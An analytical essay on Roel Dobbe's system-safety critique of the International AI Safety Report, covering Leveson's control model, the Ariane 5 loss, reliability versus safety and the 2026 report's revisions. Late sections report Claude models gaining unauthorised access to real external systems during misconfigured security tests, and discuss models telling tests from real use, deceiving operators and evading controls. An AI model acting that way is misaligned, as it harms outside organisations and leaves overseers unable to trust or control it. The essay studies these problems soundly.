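# Roel Dobbe's "AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms": a system-safety critique of the International AI Safety Report

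## The 2025 report, Dobbe's reply and the discipline he draws on

Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, published the policy brief *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* on 5 February 2025 in reply to the first International AI Safety Report. That report, which had appeared about a week earlier, surveyed the evidence on the risks of advanced AI. Dobbe objects that it treats safety as a property of AI models and their outputs. Engineers who work on aircraft or chemical plants treat safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people, organisations and rules. They call this approach system safety and have practised it for some seventy years.

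### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the attending countries agreed to back a shared scientific report on the subject. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report. His group published an interim version in May 2024 for a second summit in Seoul. Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2025) published the full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, ahead of a third summit in Paris.

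Ninety-six experts contributed to the report. Thirty-three of them sat on an advisory panel, to which 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member. In the abstract of his brief, Dobbe wrongly says that the three organisations nominated 30 experts, though he later quotes the passage correctly. Most of the other contributors wrote the text or served as senior advisers, including John McDermid of the University of York, who specialises in the safety of software-based systems. The British government provided operational support and gave the experts full discretion over the content.

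Bengio and colleagues covered only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. They asked what it can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist for mitigating those risks. The chapter on the third question is titled "Technical approaches to risk management". They recommend no specific policies, since they meant to supply evidence and leave the choices to governments. Some of what Dobbe finds missing is therefore outside the report's scope. But this only partly excuses the omissions, because one can describe how a company's management or a regulator's rules contribute to accidents without recommending a policy.

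### An engineer's reply

Dobbe came to AI from control engineering, the study of how to keep a process within bounds by measuring it and acting on it. His TU Delft profile lists degrees in mechanical engineering and in systems and control, followed by a doctorate under Claire Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018. He spent the next two years at the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social consequences of AI. At Delft he directs the Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab, whose members study public services, energy systems and healthcare. A sociotechnical system is one whose behaviour arises from people, organisations and technology interacting. Dobbe holds that safety exists only at that level, and wrote "A knife cannot be safe, neither can an AI model" in an abstract for the University of Edinburgh's *Governance Node Seminar*.

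He wrote the brief in a hurry because two deadlines were close. The Paris summit opened on 10 February, and the EU was drafting its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to guide developers in meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Bengio chaired the Code's working group on technical mitigation of systemic risk, so Dobbe's criticism of the 2025 report's framing also applied to what might soon become European practice. Dobbe calls his response "by no means comprehensive" and admits that some obvious references are missing. The reasoning behind it is in the older work he relies on, most of it by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

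### Hazards, losses and constraints

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, traces system safety to American aerospace engineers of the 1950s, who were dealing with increasingly complex military aircraft and ballistic missiles. She started as a computer scientist. In the first week of her first academic post, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her about a "software safety" problem on a torpedo, after several of her colleagues had each referred him to someone else. By about 2000 she had concluded that the field was stalled because its methods still relied on assumptions made for machines without software.

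An accident, in her vocabulary, is an event involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. The loss can be death or injury, but also wrecked equipment, a failed mission, lost money or lost information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside the system. A toxic gas leak at a chemical plant, for example, is a hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends on the wind and on who is downwind, which the plant's designers cannot control, but they can do a good deal to prevent the leak. Defining hazards this way focuses designers on states they have some power to rule out.

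A safety constraint is a rule that keeps the system out of a hazardous state. For example, the doors of an automated train must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform. They must also open anywhere in an emergency, so constraints can conflict, and engineers have to resolve this in the design. Leveson distinguishes constraints from requirements, which follow from the system's purpose. The chemical plant is required to make chemicals, under the constraint that it must not poison the neighbours. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, and failure as not meeting them. By these definitions, a component can be perfectly reliable and still contribute to an accident.

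Engineers traditionally model an accident as a chain of failures. For example, a valve sticks, pressure rises and a tank bursts. They break the chain with a stronger valve, a spare one or a barrier. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, keeps such chains as one case among several, because parts still break. But software does not wear out. It leads to losses when it does what its developers intended and the intention was wrong for the situation. People now spend more time supervising automation than working the machinery, and they make mistakes because they have lost track of what state the automation is in.

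Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP, a controller (a person, a computer or both) sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller relies on a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. When that picture no longer matches the process, the controller may take a harmful action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too early or too late. Managers and regulators are also controllers, one or more levels up, and their control actions are budgets, procedures and inspections. An accident means that this structure failed to enforce a safety constraint.

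In this approach, risk depends on how strongly the controls enforce the constraints, rather than on the probability of a failure combined with its severity. This makes it easier to account for negligent management but harder to produce a single figure for comparing dangers. The evidence that the newer tools do better is also recent. In 2026 Leveson still described scientific comparisons with the older ones as "beginning".

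### An accident without a broken part

Leveson's usual illustration is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft whose software probably mistook a jolt from its unfolding legs for touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres up. The JPL Special Review Board, in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), had no telemetry from the descent and could not rule out other causes. Investigators had far better evidence about the failed first flight of the European launcher Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), had telemetry, simulations and memory recovered from two computers in the wreckage, and considered the technical causes established beyond reasonable doubt.

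The rocket carried two identical inertial reference units, one active and one spare, which computed its orientation and movement. Both ran software from the older Ariane 4, including a function for aligning the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for some 40 seconds of flight so that engineers could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. It had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and about 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a number related to that speed became too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit format, which caused an error.

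The specification required the units to report any such error, store the details and shut the processor down. The spare stopped first. The active unit stopped a fraction of a second later, for the same reason, and sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to full deflection. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees off its line of flight, the boosters tore away and the self-destruct system fired as intended.

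In Leveson's terms, the main computer was a controller whose process model no longer matched the rocket. Long before the launch, engineers had found seven variables at risk of this error but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but they were wrong about the one that overflowed. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it. The Board attributed the instruction to shut the processor down after any error to a culture that prepared only for random hardware failures. A spare is a sensible defence against such failures, but it doesn't help when the error is in software that both units share.

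Whether the units failed depends partly on the definition of failure. On Leveson's definition they did not, because they met their specification; the supplier, as the Board put it, "was only following the specification given to it". But one can also say they failed, because their job was to report the rocket's attitude and they stopped reporting it. The Board itself refers to their "failure" in its chronology, and it blames errors of specification and design in the software. On either definition, a sturdier unit built to the same specification would also have shut down, and so would a third unit.

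Ariane was not an isolated case. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson studied five losses or near-losses of spacecraft from the 1990s and found that in most cases the components had operated according to their specifications. She chose accidents that involved software, so the five show that such accidents happen to competent organisations, but they provide little evidence of how common they are among accidents in general.

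### Seven lessons for AI

Dobbe had applied these ideas to AI three years before the brief. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, he takes seven lessons from Leveson's book and states what each implies for AI.

1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, so one should look for hazards in the whole system. Developers can correct a crime-prediction model for bias, and police who use it at their own discretion may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already over-police. Those arrests then become data for the next model.
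2. Chains of events describe accidents poorly, and constraints describe them better. When a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida in 2016 and its driver died, the company pointed out that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer. US investigators found that the design had let the driver disengage for long periods, and that the system could not have recognised the crossing truck anyway.
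3. Probabilities may be a poor way to understand risk. Dobbe would have designers write down a process model with the goals and constraints, the actions open to the controller, what it can observe, and how the process behaves. He finds no such model behind the risk-classification system in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud.
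4. Operator error is a product of the operator's environment. The test driver of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had been looking at her phone. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and no adequate measures against complacency.
5. Reliable software is not necessarily safe. Most serious software accidents go back to flawed requirements, and Leveson's "curse of flexibility" makes such flaws likelier: no physical limit restrains the design of software, so it grows until nobody understands it. Dobbe recommends STPA, her method of hazard analysis.
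6. Systems drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs. Audits, accident investigations and reporting systems can catch the drift.
7. Blame is the enemy of safety, because people who fear it hide what they know. Dobbe's counter-example to a good safety culture is Boeing, which skipped checks on the 737 MAX under competitive pressure.

These cases are persuasive about where to look after an accident, but they are weaker evidence that the method works in advance, because in none of them had anyone done a system-safety analysis to compare with the outcome. Dobbe calls it naive to suppose that the strategies carry over to AI straightforwardly, and warns that any formal model of a system also fixes who holds power in it. Another difficulty is that nearly all his examples are machines with one job, such as steering a car or scoring a benefits claim, for which an engineer can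 at least say what the controlled process is. Large language models, which he calls "unsafe by design", get only one paragraph, under the fifth lesson, but they and similar systems are the main subject of the 2025 brief.

### The plan of the brief

Dobbe summarizes the 2025 report's conclusions and then makes nine criticisms. He argues that the debate on AI safety is stuck in technical terms, that these terms alone cannot capture either AI or safety, and that researchers mistake a model's reliability for safety. He objects to the phrase "unintended harms" for malfunctions that developers can foresee. He also argues that a sociotechnical system is more than the sum of its parts and that engineers can build safety only into systems, never into a model by itself. He then applies the curse of flexibility to general-purpose AI and attacks the belief that bigger models are better. Finally, he criticizes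 post hoc mitigation, the safeguards that developers add to a finished model, such as further training on human feedback or an output filter.

Dobbe concludes in a heading that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, but the text under it is milder. He answers "In some ways, yes" to the question of whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe, and suggests that building something simpler makes more sense for many safety-critical uses.

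The AI Act relies on product-safety standards. Dobbe thinks these will never be enough because they concentrate on technical measures, so he wants the EU to use the Code of Practice to add organisational ones. He also proposes system safety as a foundation for "public interest AI", a theme of the Paris summit. He argues that the public would never have trusted aircraft without safety management, and that the people who bear the hazards of AI should have a say in what counts as safe.

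## How the report defines an AI system and its safety

Dobbe bases much of his case on two glossary entries in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues define a system as an application for users, built from "one or more AI models" and parts such as an interface or a content filter. They define the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and their examples are dangerous information, malicious uses, and damaging malfunctions in high-stakes settings.

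### Where the system ends

Dobbe is surprised that the glossary has no entry for "AI system", but this is a minor point because the entry for "system" serves the same purpose. His more serious objection is that this entry covers only technology, which he considers a subsystem of a larger system. Following Leveson, he holds that safety emerges from all the parts of a system working together in their environment, so one can judge it only by examining them together. The parts include the model, the software that runs it, the interface, operators, users, the people affected by the system's decisions, and the protocols and work instructions in force.

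Suppose hospital nurses use a chatbot to summarise patients' notes. The glossary would define this system as the model, any filters and the chat window. If a summary omits an allergy and the patient gets the wrong drug, an analyst using that definition will look for a better model or a stricter filter. An analyst who counts the ward as part of the system could also recommend that the hospital make nurses check allergies against the original record, train them in what the chatbot tends to miss, or forbid them to use summaries when giving drugs. Dobbe lists human factors, protocols, training requirements and bans as the remedies that analysts miss when they draw the system's boundary narrowly.

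One could object that every analysis needs a boundary, and that engineers usually draw it around what they can control. In Leveson's example of the chemical plant, the wind lies outside the system. But a tired nurse using a chatbot is not much like the wind, because developers influence who uses their models and how. Bengio and colleagues list staged releases and acceptable-use policies among the ways to manage risk. A boundary around the software also suits developers better than it suits the governments the report was written for, which can license a use, require training for it or prohibit it.

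Dobbe criticizes the definition of safety less harshly. He points out that nefarious use and costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings already involve more than a model's outputs, and he sees in them "an opening to rethink AI safety". One could be harsher, because the entry is not quite coherent. The same paragraph about a poison is useful to a hospital pharmacist and dangerous to give a would-be murderer, so nobody can tell from the output alone whether the system has avoided a harmful one.

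He sees a similar division in how experts organise their work. Engineers work on the technical side of a system and social scientists on the social side, and the interaction between the two gets lost. His example is the EU's Code of Practice, whose drafters assigned technical and non-technical measures to different working groups, so the draft separated them too. In the hospital, one group might set a standard for the chatbot's error rate and another might write a rule on staff training, without either asking how many errors a nurse can catch at the end of a night shift.

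Dobbe is only partly right that the 2025 report shows the same divide. Computer scientists and policy researchers wrote it as a single group, and their table of risk-management methods includes both red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and whistleblower protection. But they discuss the obstacles to managing risk under separate "technical" and "societal" headings, and Dobbe argues that the worst problems are often technical and societal at once.

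### Foreseeable malfunctions

Dobbe's complaint about "unintended harm" concerns the 2025 report's section on malfunctions. He quotes its statement that serious risks can arise "even when users have no intention to cause harm", and asks whose intentions matter. A layperson can't be expected to spot a flaw in a language model. But developers can foresee a kind of malfunction once they know it occurs in use, and Dobbe holds those who develop or deploy the system responsible for preventing it. Describing the harm only in terms of what the user intended can shift that responsibility to the user.

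He connects this with what Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper on humans and robots. The term describes a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The test driver in Uber's fatal crash in Arizona is a plausible but imperfect example, because her own inattention contributed to the crash alongside the company's poor oversight.

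Dobbe claims only that the framing "could be read as" passing responsibility to users, and the wording of the 2025 report partly supports him. In the glossary, Bengio and colleagues define malfunctioning as a failure to operate as intended "by its developer or user", but they don't say what happens when the two intend different things. They also criticise developers, however, writing that developers have not always managed to prevent even "well-known and overtly harmful behaviours" in "foreseeable circumstances". For instance, users found ways around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release. On liability, they add that people and companies are accountable in principle, but that tracing a harm to those responsible is very hard when models are opaque and developers keep their procedures secret.

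Dobbe describes developers as actors who "may easily foresee and prevent" such problems, but the record of o1 suggests that foreseeing them is much easier than preventing them. A company can be sure that someone will get around its safeguards without knowing how to stop them. It can still decide whether to release the model, to whom and for which purposes. Those decisions are remedies outside the software, so the difficulty of prevention supports his argument about the boundary.

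### How far the charge fits the 2025 report

Section 3.1 of the 2025 report is broader than the title of chapter 3, "Technical approaches to risk management", suggests. In it, Bengio and colleagues recommend a system-safety approach, which they say includes "organisational structures, and human factors". They cite Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* for the point that accidents may have more complex causes than broken components. They criticise current evaluations for concentrating on the model and "glossing over" the design of the wider system, the uses and the audience. They also call "risk" and "safety" contentious concepts, since the words leave open whose safety is at stake, and they want affected communities to help assess the risks. In section 3.2 they describe how competition gives developers an incentive to skimp on safety.

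Dobbe calls the report's endorsement of system safety encouraging but complains that the executive summary omits it. He also agrees with the report's finding that tests miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. He does not discuss the passage on contested concepts, although it is close to his view that people who face the hazards should have a say in what counts as safe.

However, the endorsement has little effect on the rest of the chapter. In the table of methods, the row on "safety analysis" describes a way to anticipate how component failures could lead to hazards in the whole system. This is the older picture of accidents, which the authors qualify a few pages later when they cite Leveson. Their example for general-purpose AI is studying how the security of the training data affects the security of "the overall model", which still treats the model as the whole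 system. The chapter's longest section, 23 of its 57 pages, is on mitigation and monitoring. Its three parts cover training more trustworthy models, monitoring and intervention, and technical methods for privacy.

The report and Leveson also define "hazard" differently, which Dobbe does not mention. For Leveson, a hazard is a state of the system, but Bengio and colleagues define it as "any event or activity" that could cause harm. At a chemical plant, they would count a burglar's visit as a hazard, while Leveson would count a tank that a burglar could open. Someone who adopts system safety but keeps the report's definition may spend more time listing threats than redesigning the tank.

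Dobbe is right that the 2025 report treats the social side of safety as context for a set of technical remedies, and that its definitions make this treatment look natural. But its authors did not overlook the social side, if that is what he means. The report is a survey, and if most research on making general-purpose AI safer is about models, an accurate summary will be mostly about models too. The authors say openly that this leaves gaps.

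### What changed in the 2026 report

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), revises several of the passages at issue.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| System | Models plus components such as interfaces and filters | Models plus components such as a chat interface |
| Safety | Avoiding harmful outputs | Being "unlikely to cause harm" through misuse or malfunction |
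| Hazard | Event or activity that could cause harm, including social disruption and environmental damage | Event or activity that could cause harm, such as death or injury |
| Safety analysis | Looks for component failures that lead to hazards | Looks also for process failures and for interactions with human factors and surroundings |
| Chapter 3 | "Technical approaches to risk management" | "Risk management" |
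| Topics under systemic risk | Six | Two |

The new definition of safety is an improvement by Dobbe's standards, because harm happens to people in some situation, and one has to look at the situation to judge whether harm is likely. But the definition mentions only misuse and malfunctions. It leaves out the report's third category, systemic risks, which the authors define as risks that arise when AI changes "human behaviour, organisational practices, or societal structures". Read strictly, the definition therefore excludes the risks in which people and organisations matter most. This may be an accident of drafting, since the report does cover systemic risks.

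The definition of a system still leaves out people. The entry's heading is now "(AI) System", which resolves a minor complaint of Dobbe's but not this objection. A new entry, "deployment environment", covers the use of a system together with the "technical and institutional context in which it operates". The glossary therefore treats the hospital ward as part of the system's environment, not as part of the system. Analysts can still study the environment carefully, but they may take it as given and fit the software to the ward when changing the ward would be easier.

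System safety is better represented among the methods. The glossary has an entry for STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, and Bengio and colleagues list it in the table as an approach that researchers have applied to AI. They cite four works: Dobbe's 2022 handbook chapter, a safety document from the self-driving car company Waymo, Simon Mylius's application of STPA to advanced AI, and a 2023 study of text-to-image models by Shalaleh Rismani and others. Rismani, who wrote a 2024 paper on hazard analysis with Dobbe, was one of the four core writers of the 2026 report. The acknowledgements list Dobbe and Mylius among several dozen informal reviewers.

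The evidence doesn't show that Dobbe's brief brought about these changes. Bengio and colleagues had already cited Leveson and an earlier paper by Rismani in 2025, before Dobbe wrote the brief. Rismani's role as a core writer could explain the new material just as well, and an informal reviewer may have had a lot of influence or none.

Chapter 3 has also changed in substance. Its first section now treats "technical and institutional challenges" together, and its last is about societal resilience, the ability of institutions and communities to withstand shocks from AI and recover from them. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, teaching media literacy and preparing for cyberattacks. This last section attributes risks to a model's interactions with individuals, organisations and institutions as well as to the model itself, which is nearly Dobbe's position. It acknowledges that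 most of these resilience measures are untested. Funding is also modest. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems total up to £4 million, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024.

Dobbe would probably not be satisfied, because he wants designers to integrate non-technical measures "rather than adding on" to technical ones. Bengio and colleagues present resilience as a further layer of defence in case technical safeguards fail. This is sensible, since some safeguards will fail, but a layer outside the product does not require anybody to design the product and its use together. Media literacy classes may help people recognise a fake video, but they do not affect how a hospital arranges for a summary to be checked.

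Although the 2026 report has moved towards Dobbe's view of how harm arises, its scope is narrower. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and, according to a footnote, no longer covers issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Under systemic risk, it now covers only labour markets and human autonomy, the latter a new topic. Bengio explains that, after "extensive consultation", the authors wanted to complement other work, including that of a new UN scientific panel. This partly answers Dobbe's question about how the first edition's authors chose their list of risks and who took part, but Bengio's explanation does not identify the people consulted. In the brief, Dobbe stresses several of the dropped topics, especially the environment.

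### Is AI safety a branch of engineering?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a very broad concept of AI safety, on which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. They argue against the "Engineering Conception", which one might infer from the idea that safety belongs to whole systems. On that conception, work belongs to the field only to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering. They hold that the best concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical research belongs together, and that adopting it should help to reduce harm.

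They think the rival fails both tests. It would exclude some of the field's central work, such as research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power almost regardless of their goals. It would also exclude proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them. A community that thought this way would neglect such research, and governments would hear only from engineers. Developers could then claim to be committed to safety while ignoring everything outside the discipline.

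Harding and Kirk-Giannini list Dobbe's 2022 chapter in a footnote among works that connect AI safety with safety engineering. They say some of these works make only the weaker claim that AI safety should learn from safety engineering, which they are not arguing against. Most of what Dobbe writes fits this weaker claim. He calls system safety a "blueprint" for overcoming the shortcomings of technical approaches, and he does not try to decide which research belongs to AI safety.

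Dobbe could also reply that Harding and Kirk-Giannini underestimate how much system safety includes. In a passage Dobbe quotes in the brief, Leveson counts politics, managers' attitudes, the legal system and the licensing of critical systems among its concerns. Licensing large models would then be an ordinary example of a regulator acting as a controller. Even research on power-seeking might qualify as system safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that studies of badly specified rewards, where an AI learns to pursue the wrong measure of success, can count as identifying hazards, and the claim that agents will seek power arguably identifies one too.

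But if safety engineering includes philosophy and law, little distinguishes it from any other attempt to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate this objection, noting that if the two fields shared only an aim, the engineering conception would be no different from their own. The objection doesn't undermine Dobbe's main claim, which is about evidence. Whatever we call the research, it can't establish that a chatbot is safe in a hospital without examining the hospital.

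Their remark that autonomous agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering is harder to answer. A valve behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, but Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a controller may get misleading feedback from the model it is supposed to control. Including operators and managers in the system does not solve this, and Dobbe mentions loss of control only in passing in the brief.

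Dobbe and his critics have similar views on the field's scope, though. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on bias and privacy to count as AI safety, and they oppose separate "ethics" and "safety" teams in AI companies for much the same reason that Dobbe opposes separate working groups. By their standard, the topics that Bengio and colleagues dropped in 2026 are still safety topics, even if it makes sense to leave them to another panel.

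## Why a reliable model is not a safe system, and whether general-purpose AI can be safe

Developers mostly judge whether an AI system is safe by how often its model gets things wrong. Dobbe thinks this mistakes reliability for safety. He takes from Leveson the claim that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety.

Dobbe uses facial recognition to show that reliability is not sufficient for safety. The technology has become steadily more accurate, which makes it more useful to a government that wants to persecute a minority, so people can be harmed without anything malfunctioning. To show that reliability is not necessary, he turns to AI weather forecasts in aviation. A wrong forecast can be expensive, but live measurements correct it and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather, so the forecasting model can be wrong fairly often without endangering anyone. The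 measurements and the pilots do have to be dependable, because the system can tolerate any one component being unreliable but not all of them at once.

Dobbe's evidence that the 2025 report confuses reliability with safety is thin. He quotes its finding that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions" and takes this as a sign that the report is preoccupied with models and reliability. But one can say that a safeguard doesn't work reliably without thinking that reliable models are safe. In Leveson's terms, safety requires controls that dependably enforce the safety constraints. The report's definition of safety as avoiding harmful outputs is better evidence for his charge.

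### A benefits office

A model can become more reliable without making the system safer, as in this invented example. A language model drafts 10,000 letters for a benefits office, and staff check each draft before it goes out. The office then buys a model that makes half as many mistakes. The staff come to trust it and read its drafts less carefully.

| | Wrong drafts | Share that staff catch | Wrong letters sent |
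|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 100 (1%) | 90% | 10 |
| Better model, trusting staff | 50 (0.5%) | 20% | 40 |
| Better model, careful staff | 50 (0.5%) | 90% | 5 |
| Poor model, very careful staff | 500 (5%) | 98% | 10 |

The number of wrong letters sent is the number of drafts, times the model's error rate, times the share of errors that staff miss. With the better model, the office sends fewer wrong letters than before only if its staff still catch more than 80 per cent of the errors. Testing the model won't show what share they catch, but the office could measure it, for instance by planting a few deliberate mistakes each week. The poor model does no more harm than the first one, though checking its drafts might take more staff than the office can afford.

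The fall from 90 to 20 per cent is realistic in direction, though it is not a forecast. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on automation to argue that people who serve as backups to a machine grow complacent and lose track of what is happening. They see the same thing in the in-car footage from Uber's fatal crash in Arizona.

A system can cause harm even when the model and the office are both reliable. Suppose the office's rules demand full repayment within a week from anyone who forgot a signature. Every letter could be correct, leaving the staff no errors to catch, and some families would still be unable to pay the rent. Kroll and colleagues give a real case of a flawed requirement. An American healthcare model used the cost of patients' treatment to measure how ill they were and choose who got extra care. Its developers had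 been worried about bias, but the model still underestimated Black patients' needs. Because Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, even a model that predicted costs perfectly could make this error.

The AUC in their title is the area under the curve, a common score for a model's performance. Kroll and colleagues take a milder position than Dobbe because they consider good scores necessary for responsible design, but they agree that such scores do not establish safety. They also warn against treating a large model as a single component with no harmful interactions inside it, since in their view it combines a great many components, inputs and human choices.

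Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI". In a self-driving car, conventional engineering surrounds the AI. Engineers can treat the AI as an untrusted black box and have other software check it while the car is moving. When the product is little more than a language model with a prompt, developers are tempted to make the model itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby think this will always be imperfect, because further training has to suppress "huge numbers of individually rare defects". They want external checks, preferably ones that work differently from the model and can be shown to be more reliable.

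How well that works depends on the task. In the benefits office, an ordinary program can compare the sum in each letter with the case file, but checking whether the letter's explanation will mislead a frightened claimant would take another AI or a person. Whether an unreliable model is tolerable depends on whether anything else can catch its errors, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, though their two-page position paper reports no experiment.

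### The oxymoron argument

Dobbe's heading "Safe General-Purpose AI is an oxymoron" rests on four premises, which he does not list but readers can gather from the brief.

1. One can claim that something is safe only for a particular context of use.
2. A general-purpose model has no fixed context of use.
3. The more general a model is, the more complex it becomes, until nobody fully understands it.
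4. Safeguards added to a finished model cannot rule out unsafe outputs.

The premise about complexity is Leveson's curse of flexibility, the tendency of software to become too complex for its makers to understand. When software goes wrong, a company under commercial pressure adds another layer of software instead of revisiting the design. Dobbe calls generative AI the "epitome" of the curse. He adds that companies that build products on somebody else's model repeat an old outsourcing mistake, because the people who make the software are far from those who know the hospital or power grid where it is used.

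Dobbe combines two kinds of ignorance here. Leveson thinks the most serious trouble comes from ignorance about requirements, when people don't know what a program is for or what it must never do. Dobbe supports this point with the 2025 report's finding that researchers cannot yet explain how large models work inside, which is ignorance about mechanisms. Better tools for looking inside a model would help with the second kind, but they wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should explain a poison to a stranger who says she is a pharmacist. Ignorance about requirements is closer to what Leveson means and is probably harder to fix in a general-purpose product.

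The premise about safeguards concerns post hoc mitigation. Dobbe points out that mitigating a risk means accepting that some of it will remain. Training on human feedback or filtering outputs may make a model more reliable, but he thinks it is impossible to rule out every unsafe output from a model so flexible and opaque.

The first two premises support the weak conclusion that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as safe in isolation. This conclusion is sound, so a buyer can't rely on a model's test results alone. But a chatbot that summarises notes on one hospital ward has a context, so the conclusion doesn't settle whether that chatbot is safe.

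The strong conclusion is that systems built on general-purpose models are unsafe, so critical uses need simpler ones. Dobbe would need a further premise to reach it, that nothing outside the model can stop an unsafe output from causing harm. His own weather example contradicts that premise. In his discussion of mitigation, he also recommends looking for acceptable ways to work with unsafe outputs, and reconsidering the use of the model if there are none. The premise that safety depends on context implies that one can't call a model unsafe without knowing its use, just as one can't call it safe.

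Dobbe recommends considering simpler models for many safety-critical uses. This is a sensible rule of thumb, especially where nobody can check the outputs in time. But a simpler model still needs to be tested against the alternative in each case, because simple software can also be dangerous, as was the code that destroyed Ariane 5, which was far simpler than a language model.

Dobbe had made a stronger claim in November 2023, after the Bletchley Park summit. *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), his opinion piece for the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. It argued that frontier models, the most capable of the day, were "unsafe-by-design" and that neither certification nor licensing could ever make them safe. As a warning, it cited the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive responded to tests that found salmonella by telling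 staff to retest until the result was negative. Nine people died. The case is a good reason to distrust a company's tests of its own products, but a weaker one to reject licensing by inspectors who can enter the factory.

Dobbe also wrote in 2023 that the inherent risks of more complex models "have nothing to do with 'capabilities' or 'intelligence'". He left that sentence out of the brief, and it has held up worse than the rest of his position.

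### When the model itself is the hazard

A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen is dangerous wherever it is used, and the better it works, the more dangerous it is. Bloomfield and Rushby, who otherwise agree with Dobbe, accept that the hazards of general-purpose systems may come from their capabilities and not from any failure. A model may also have dispositions that its developers did not intend, such as a readiness to deceive its operators, and these will be present everywhere it is used. If a model can work around the people and software meant to control it, adding more of them may not help. Critics can therefore argue that the gravest hazards depend mostly on the model's capabilities and dispositions, which only research on models can discover or change.

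This objection is strong, and events in 2026 supported it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyberattack safeguards included in the released versions.

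A weaker model could not have broken in, and a more cautious one might have noticed that its targets were real and stopped. But a properly isolated network would have prevented the harm with any model. In Leveson's terms, the testers had a wrong picture of the process they controlled, and the correction came late. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

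Dobbe has a good reply to the objection. He holds that engineers should set safety goals for the whole system and translate them into requirements for its parts, including the model. If the goal is that a test must never touch a real computer, the partner must verify that the network is isolated, Anthropic must watch for outside connections, and the model must stop when it sees signs that a target is real. Getting a model to stop in such cases is research on models, and it is indispensable because the other controls can fail. The developer's organisation is also part of the system, since its managers decide what to test, how closely to watch and when to release.

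Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already argues partly in this way. Its section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, makes claims about what the models could do covertly and how they are disposed to act. It combines these with claims about the company's monitoring, code reviews and isolated test environments, and it treats use inside the company separately from use by customers. So developers can make a safety argument about a general-purpose model in a specified context, at least if they control that context.

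However, a model that lacks the knowledge to help with a pathogen lacks it in nearly every context, so evidence about the model alone is very informative about this one hazard. The case for working on the model is even stronger when developers publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because they then have little control over how people use it. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites studies in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid attempts to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Leaving the knowledge out of the original training data seems to work better. This supports Dobbe's view that safety work should start early in development, but also his critics' view that it should be done on the model itself.

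### How much the added safeguards achieve

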